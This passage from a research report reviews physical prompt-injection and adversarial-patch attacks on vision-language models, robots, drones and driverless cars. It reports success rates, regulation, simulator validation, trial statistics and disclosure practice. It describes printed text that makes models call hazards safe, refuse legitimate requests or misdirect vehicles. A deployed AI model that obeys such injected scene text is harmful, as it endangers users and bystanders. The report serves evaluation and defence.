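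*Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a smaller gap between virtual and real scenes. Li and Chen placed objects with text on them in a virtual office, home and suburb, then in real places of the same kinds, and asked models to describe the scenes. The attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.1 percent of the time in the virtual scenes and 52.3 percent in the real ones. Against GPT-4o mini, the rates were 65.1 and 55.8 percent.

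For GPT-4o mini, the averages don't show that the home was the hardest setting to attack in simulation but the easiest in reality. In the virtual home, the attack succeeded 47 and 58 percent of the time on two camera routes, compared with 66 to 76 percent in the virtual office and suburb. In the real home it succeeded 76.3 percent of the time, while the real office had the lowest rate, at 46.5 percent. A tester who used the simulation to decide which setting needed the most protection would have chosen the wrong one.

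The real rates come from 216 images, but these include copies that the researchers altered by computer, for example by blurring or darkening them. If they applied each of the five kinds of alteration they describe to every photograph, only 36 images were originals, about 12 per setting. The reversal could then be due to the particular rooms they photographed.

Li and Chen sorted replies more carefully than most studies do. They counted a success if the model followed the text or if the text changed the model's description of the scene. They counted a failure if the reply only reported the words on the object. Under the robot study's rule, some of those replies would have counted as successes.

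### Newer models

All the models in these physical tests now have successors. GPT-4o, which most of the tests used, dates from 2024. The most recent model tested on photographs of printed text was Gemini 3 Flash, in the smart-glasses study, and its results are a reason not to assume that each new generation is safer. The table compares Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the study's six tasks.

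| Attacker's aim | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the user's request | 100% | 3.8% |
| Give a wrong direction | 23.0% | 53.8% |
| Call a hazard safe | 88.4% | 0% |
| Describe a person unfairly | 76.9% | 92.3% |
| Describe an event negatively | 3.8% | 30.7% |
| Use offensive language | 19.2% | 34.6% |

The newer model resisted two kinds of attack that had nearly always worked on the older one, but did worse on the other four. With about 26 photographs per task, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the largest are not.

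Evidence on later models comes from digital tests. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (September 2026) added text to image files and asked models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, whether each picture was real or computer-generated. The paper concludes that the attacks substantially weakened detection across the model families. Misleading text therefore remained a problem in 2026, but these results don't establish how the models would respond to a printed sign seen at an angle by a moving robot. No study in this report describes such a test for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

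### Answers, commands and movements

A success in these studies can mean a wrong description, a wrong plan or a wrong movement. Smart glasses only give advice, and the wearer may notice when it is wrong, but a blind wearer told that a staircase is flat ground may not. The robot-arm study scored written plans and never moved the arm. In its printed tests, *CHAI* scored the commands that the model gave in response to photographs. A command to drive toward an obstacle is more serious than a wrong description, but a separate collision sensor could still block it.

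Burbano and colleagues used a flight simulator to test whether one attack changed where a drone landed. The drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign on it. The attack's success rate on still images with GPT-4o was lower, at 71 to 73 percent, so the rest of the system didn't reduce the error rate. However, the two tests used different simulated cities, and the paper doesn't give the number of flights.

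As with hiding and appearing attacks on road signs, the result on a real robot depends on how many times the attack has to succeed. A robot using GPT-4o might approach a sign and ask for one command at each of five distances, from five meters to one. The success rates measured on the ground robot at those distances were 36, 70, 82, 91 and 93 percent. If each command is independent, an attack that needs only one wrong command, such as a needless stop, would work on more than 99.9 percent of approaches, and one that has to control all five would work on about 17 percent. Independence is as doubtful here as it is for road signs.

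A scoring rule that looks for a target word counts an attack as equally successful whether it stops a robot in an empty corridor or sends it into an obstacle, although the needless stop would usually be less harmful.

Evidence from physical machines is mostly anecdotal. Chang and colleagues write that the weaknesses they found in simulation "reliably transfer to physical deployments", but they support this with individual cases, not success rates. In one, a robot arm using GPT-4o planned to put a toy in a box as instructed, despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. In another, words on a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. Their driving examples are edited photographs of streets. The robot cases show that both kinds of error can happen with a real camera, but not how often.

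## What evaluation standards ask for and what the evidence supports

Researchers can define a trial, a success and a baseline as they like, because no law governs how they report an attack. But manufacturers of driverless vehicles must satisfy regulators, who could require tests with altered signs as well as ordinary ones. The European Union's current rules allow such tests but don't require them.

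### Rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding conditions for approving the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that operate in a defined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. It does not cover ordinary cars that only display the signs they recognize, like those that Wang and colleagues tested on a rooftop.

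The regulation doesn't mention adversarial inputs or altered signs, although several provisions cover related risks. Manufacturers have to analyze intentional tampering with the driving system, but not with objects on the road. They also have to show that perception copes with faulty sensor data and bad weather. The approval authority has to check some difficult situations, such as an object that is hard to detect. It can also ask for extra scenarios, which could include a stickered stop sign, but it doesn't have to.

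The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including drives in which the vehicle must adapt its speed to different speed limit signs. Each sign test must take place with and without other vehicles present, but the regulation doesn't specify a number of repetitions.

The only overall safety figure is a suggested limit, given in a footnote, of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The figure covers deaths from every cause, so it can't serve as a limit on how often an attack may succeed.

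In June 2026 the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on July 30, and they have six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them object.

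A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, is meant for countries such as the United States that belong to a different vehicle agreement. Each country would still have to adopt the text into its national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Both UN texts depend less on fixed tests than the EU regulation does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft global regulation doesn't rely on explicit performance metrics, although it calls for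 track tests, road tests and simulations.

NHTSA's summary of the draft lists six groups of provisions, none specific to altered objects. The full text may still cover them, and a safety case could address them anyway. But if the rules don't prescribe a test, whether one is done depends on the manufacturer and the assessor. The UN's guidance document, which was still under revision in September 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs, would be a natural place to recommend one.

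### Between safety and security

An altered sign that a vehicle misreads is hard to classify as either a safety problem or a security problem. The error looks like an ordinary safety problem because the vehicle's electronics work as designed and nobody has broken into them, but someone caused it on purpose, as in a security problem.

The EU regulation relies on UN Regulation 155, which is also binding in the EU, to address cyber threats. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to test their protections, but it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. The EU regulation cites it in two provisions. The first protects the driving system from "unauthorised access". A person who puts a sticker on a sign needs no access to the vehicle, so a manufacturer could comply with this provision without considering stickers. The second covers cyber threats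 to safety, and it is less clear whether a sticker counts as one.

The main industry standards are voluntary, and they divide the subject in a similar way. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronics. ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous product without setting a pass mark. These documents mainly guide how manufacturers identify and argue about risk. The EU regulation gives some of them indirect legal weight, because assessors under it must be competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448 and able to connect it with ISO/SAE 21434.

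Two other documents cover adversarial attacks directly, but neither requires a physical test or sets a maximum attack success rate. NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary US guide to the terminology of attacks on machine learning, classes inputs that cause errors at the time of use as evasion attacks, including physical ones. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes ("adversarial examples").

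The EU postponed the Act's high-risk requirements in July 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Face recognition cameras could therefore come under Article 15 in late 2027.

The Act applies to road vehicles only indirectly, through the EU's vehicle rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. Article 109 covers rules made under the same vehicle-safety law as Regulation 2022/1426, so the Commission will have to consider adversarial examples when it next revises that regulation, though it won't have to require a test for them.

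The latest revision, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026), didn't add one. It added detailed tests for self-parking cars and left the rules on simulation unchanged.

### How regulators judge a simulator

Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer may use simulation to support its safety case, especially for situations that are difficult to create on a track. Simulation can't replace the compulsory physical tests. The manufacturer must also show in a simulation handbook that the simulator is credible.

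To validate a simulator, evaluators first state its purpose, assumptions and limits. They then choose quantities to compare with the real world, such as how often the system detects an object or when the vehicle starts to brake, and set a tolerance for the difference between simulated and real results. Next, they compare the two in a set of validation scenarios.

The manufacturer must also vary the simulator's inputs to find which affect the results most. Finally, it must estimate how errors in the data, settings and model structure affect the output, and add a safety margin if the uncertainty requires one. The authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests. This process defines an "envelope" of uses for which the simulator counts as evidence.

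Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test, which is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from brakes to cameras. The UN draft takes a similar approach but also requires physical tests, such as track tests, to be credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposal from June 2026, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in separate UN work on virtual testing for vehicles in general, experts still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels.

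The EU procedure does not require validation scenarios to include altered objects. A simulator could therefore match reality closely for ordinary signs and pass the assessment, but still mispredict the effects of patches. A patch's success can depend heavily on color and, as in the REAP benchmark, on how the software renders light.

The procedure would work for altered objects if a regulator asked for them. For example, Yuan and Zhang compared printed patches with two kinds of digital copy, a three-dimensional rendering and a flat overlay. If the tolerance were 10 percentage points, both copies would pass on overall success rate, because the rendering is within 1 point of the printed patches and the overlay is within 7. But if each of the eight combinations of distance and angle were judged separately, the overlay would pass only one. The rendering would pass all six within 3 meters and fail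 both beyond that.

The rendering would therefore count as valid only up to 3 meters, which is too short for a car that has to detect a stop sign from 20 or 30 meters away. This suggests that a rule on simulator credibility should require simulated and physical results to agree within each range of conditions, since both methods would have passed on an overall average.

### Who takes part in physical trials

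A physical test can also be too narrow to support a general claim. In 2020, Albert and colleagues reviewed seven papers on attacks worn as hats, clothing or eyewear. Four of the papers gave no demographic details about the wearers, and only one reported their race. Many of the wearers were the papers' own researchers or their colleagues. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height, weight or way of wearing the garment.

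With so few people, a trial can't show whether an attack works equally well on everyone. Suppose a patterned shirt fails to hide one person in five. A test on one volunteer has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, a test on five has a 33 percent chance, and a test on ten still has an 11 percent chance. Taking more photographs of the same volunteers doesn't lower these chances. The monitor experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that differences between people can be large.

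The review argues that the seven papers could not have detected a difference in attack success by skin color, body shape or gender. It doesn't establish that such a difference exists. The review is also small, some of its papers had been widely covered in the press, and it left out attacks on objects such as stop signs.

None of the seven papers discussed consent or formal ethical approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. People outside the trials may face greater risks. Several of the reviewers had heard from advocates who wanted to use such attacks in dangerous situations, where a person could be identified if a shirt that worked on one researcher failed for them. Albert and colleagues recommend testing people of different builds and physical abilities from the front, side and back, and including groups under heavier surveillance. They also want journals to require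 papers to state a trial's limits clearly in the introduction and conclusion as well as the methods.

### What a test report should contain

Most of the reporting problems are easy to fix. The table lists what a report on a physical attack should include and gives an example of what goes wrong when each item is missing.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Error rates with no attack and with a plain or random pattern of the same size | More than half of a 71.2 percent success rate came from distances at which the detector found no ordinary signs either |
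| Digital and physical results for the same patterns | A loss of 6 points in print becomes about 20 after allowing for how the team chose its prints |
| Separate results by distance, angle and light | Flat overlays were within 7 points of the printed rate overall, but 60 points off at close range from the side |
| Results for each product, with its hardware and software version | One of four commercial cars accounted for every successful attack |
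| The outcome of each whole approach or task | Two attacks that each fooled a detector in about 70 percent of frames caused violations in 0 and 40 percent of runs |
| The number of independent trials and an uncertainty interval | Three failed attacks in three runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 percent |

A team running a paired trial can print a random sample of the patterns instead of all of them, as long as it draws the sample before looking at the digital results. Printing only the patterns that perform best digitally is fine for showing that an attack can work, but it biases any estimate of how much effectiveness the attack loses in print.

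The team should also decide in advance what counts as a trial and a success. For a stop sign, one trial could be a complete approach, and success could mean the vehicle crosses the line without stopping. Frame-level rates are still worth reporting because they help explain why an approach failed. For printed text, the control should be a sign of the same size with neutral words.

Because an attacker can choose where to put a sign, the report should give the result for the worst condition as well as the average. But the worst of 20 small groups of trials will often look bad by chance, so the team should repeat that condition with new trials before drawing conclusions from it.

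Shared test sets would make results easier to compare, but they are scarce. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 115 focused on defenses and only 10 on datasets or benchmarks.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a certain attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. By the calculation used for the three-run car tests, ruling out a rate of 1 percent or more at 95 percent confidence takes enough independent trials, *n*, that the chance of seeing no successes at a true rate of 1 percent is no higher than 5 percent:

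0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The manufacturer therefore needs 299 trials without a single successful attack. If some attacks succeed, it needs more:

| Rate to rule out | Trials with no successes | Trials with one success | Trials with two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The manufacturer has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans for 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees one success, a product with a true rate of exactly 1 percent will pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

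The 1 percent target is only an example, and none of the rules described here sets it. A stricter target requires many more trials, since ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials without a successful attack. A tester could reasonably accept a looser limit for an error that makes a dashboard show the wrong speed than for one that makes a driverless vehicle run a stop sign.

The 299 trials also have to cover the conditions of interest. A manufacturer could run 60 approaches in each of five conditions, such as sun, shade, dusk, rain and headlights. If no attack succeeds in any of the 300, the average success rate across the five conditions is below 1 percent. But the 60 trials in each condition show only that the rate there is below about 5 percent. An attack that succeeds 4 percent of the time in rain and never in the other four conditions would average 0.8 percent.

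Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Thirty approaches on one afternoon share the same light, the same print and perhaps the same smudge on the lens. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (trials per session − 1) × correlation within a session

With 300 trials in ten sessions of 30, and a modest within-session correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, which rule out only rates above roughly 3.8 percent. Spreading the same number of approaches over more days, prints and vehicles is better than collecting them in one session. Testing several copies of the same car also guards against mistaking a fault in one camera for a property of the model.

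### The case for simulation

The strongest objection to this protocol is the time it takes. On the rooftop, 42 approaches with one car took more than two hours. At that pace, 299 approaches would take over 14 hours for one sign on one car, not counting repeats in different lighting. *PADetBench* tested each attack in 7,200 simulated situations.

*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) makes the same case for driver-assistance tests in general. It describes physical validation as accurate but "costly, slow, and not scalable", and compares real and virtual results with the aim of making approval fully virtual. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it proposed an explanation of the draft UN regulation under which assessors could run confirmatory tests virtually if the tests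 are within the simulator's scope.

Physical testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate overall safety. To show a rate below the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, at 95 percent confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, reaching that total would take about five and a half years.

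This argument is much weaker for attacks, because a tester can put up an altered sign instead of waiting for someone to alter one. A few hundred approaches can then give a useful estimate of how often the vehicle fails when the sign is there. Two weeks of track time is a substantial expense for a university group, but a small one for a company about to sell thousands of vehicles.

Software updates are a better reason to use simulation. A new version may respond differently to the same sign, so a physical result can be out of date within months, while a simulated test suite can be rerun overnight. However, a simulator that predicted the old detector's errors may not predict the new one's, since the two may rely on different details of the image. After a major update to perception, the manufacturer would therefore have to repeat at least some of the paired trials. The EU regulation already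 requires an identification number or version record for the approved software, which would make clear which results still apply.

Simulation is also good at finding weaknesses. Cao and colleagues used digital tests to design their altered objects, trying more shapes than any road trial could have, and a real vehicle's LiDAR then almost never detected one of them.

A sensible approach is to search for dangerous conditions in simulation, then measure the failure rate physically in the worst of them and in a random sample of the other conditions. The random sample matters because a simulator may miss a problem altogether, and manufacturers would not discover it if they physically tested only the cases that simulation flagged.

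### Sharing test materials

Other researchers can't check a result properly without the pattern that produced it. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks for their car tests, and their version of FTE transferred to other models far less often than the original paper reported. The choice of target models may explain the difference, but without the original patterns nobody can rule out an error in the rebuilt attack.

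Anyone who has the file for a pattern that hides a stop sign from a car already on the road can print it and use it as an attack. Albert and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their recommendations. They favor better testing partly because it could help people protect themselves from surveillance, but warn that more effective attacks "work both ways" and could be used against the same people.

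Most of the information readers need to judge a trial is harmless to publish. This includes the result of every approach, the distances and light levels, the size of the altered area, the software version, and all the photographs of ordinary and randomly patterned signs. Readers can recalculate success rates, baselines and intervals from these data, and they need the printable pattern only to repeat the attack.

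The EU regulation offers a model for handling sensitive attack patterns. Manufacturers give the authority a formal file but keep their confidential safety analysis, which they must open for inspection and preserve for ten years after production ends. An approved laboratory could hold attack patterns on similar terms and test new vehicles against them. This would favor established laboratories over independent researchers, who found many of these weaknesses, so the laboratory would need a fair way to give outsiders access.

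Withholding the name of the product is harder to justify for long. Wang and colleagues identified the affected car only as C2, which gave its maker time to respond but left owners unable to find out whether their car was affected. A fixed deadline for naming the product would pressure the manufacturer to fix the problem, as deadlines do for ordinary software flaws. For older cars that can't receive an update, the researchers could name the model and still withhold the pattern, since drivers can act on the warning without it.
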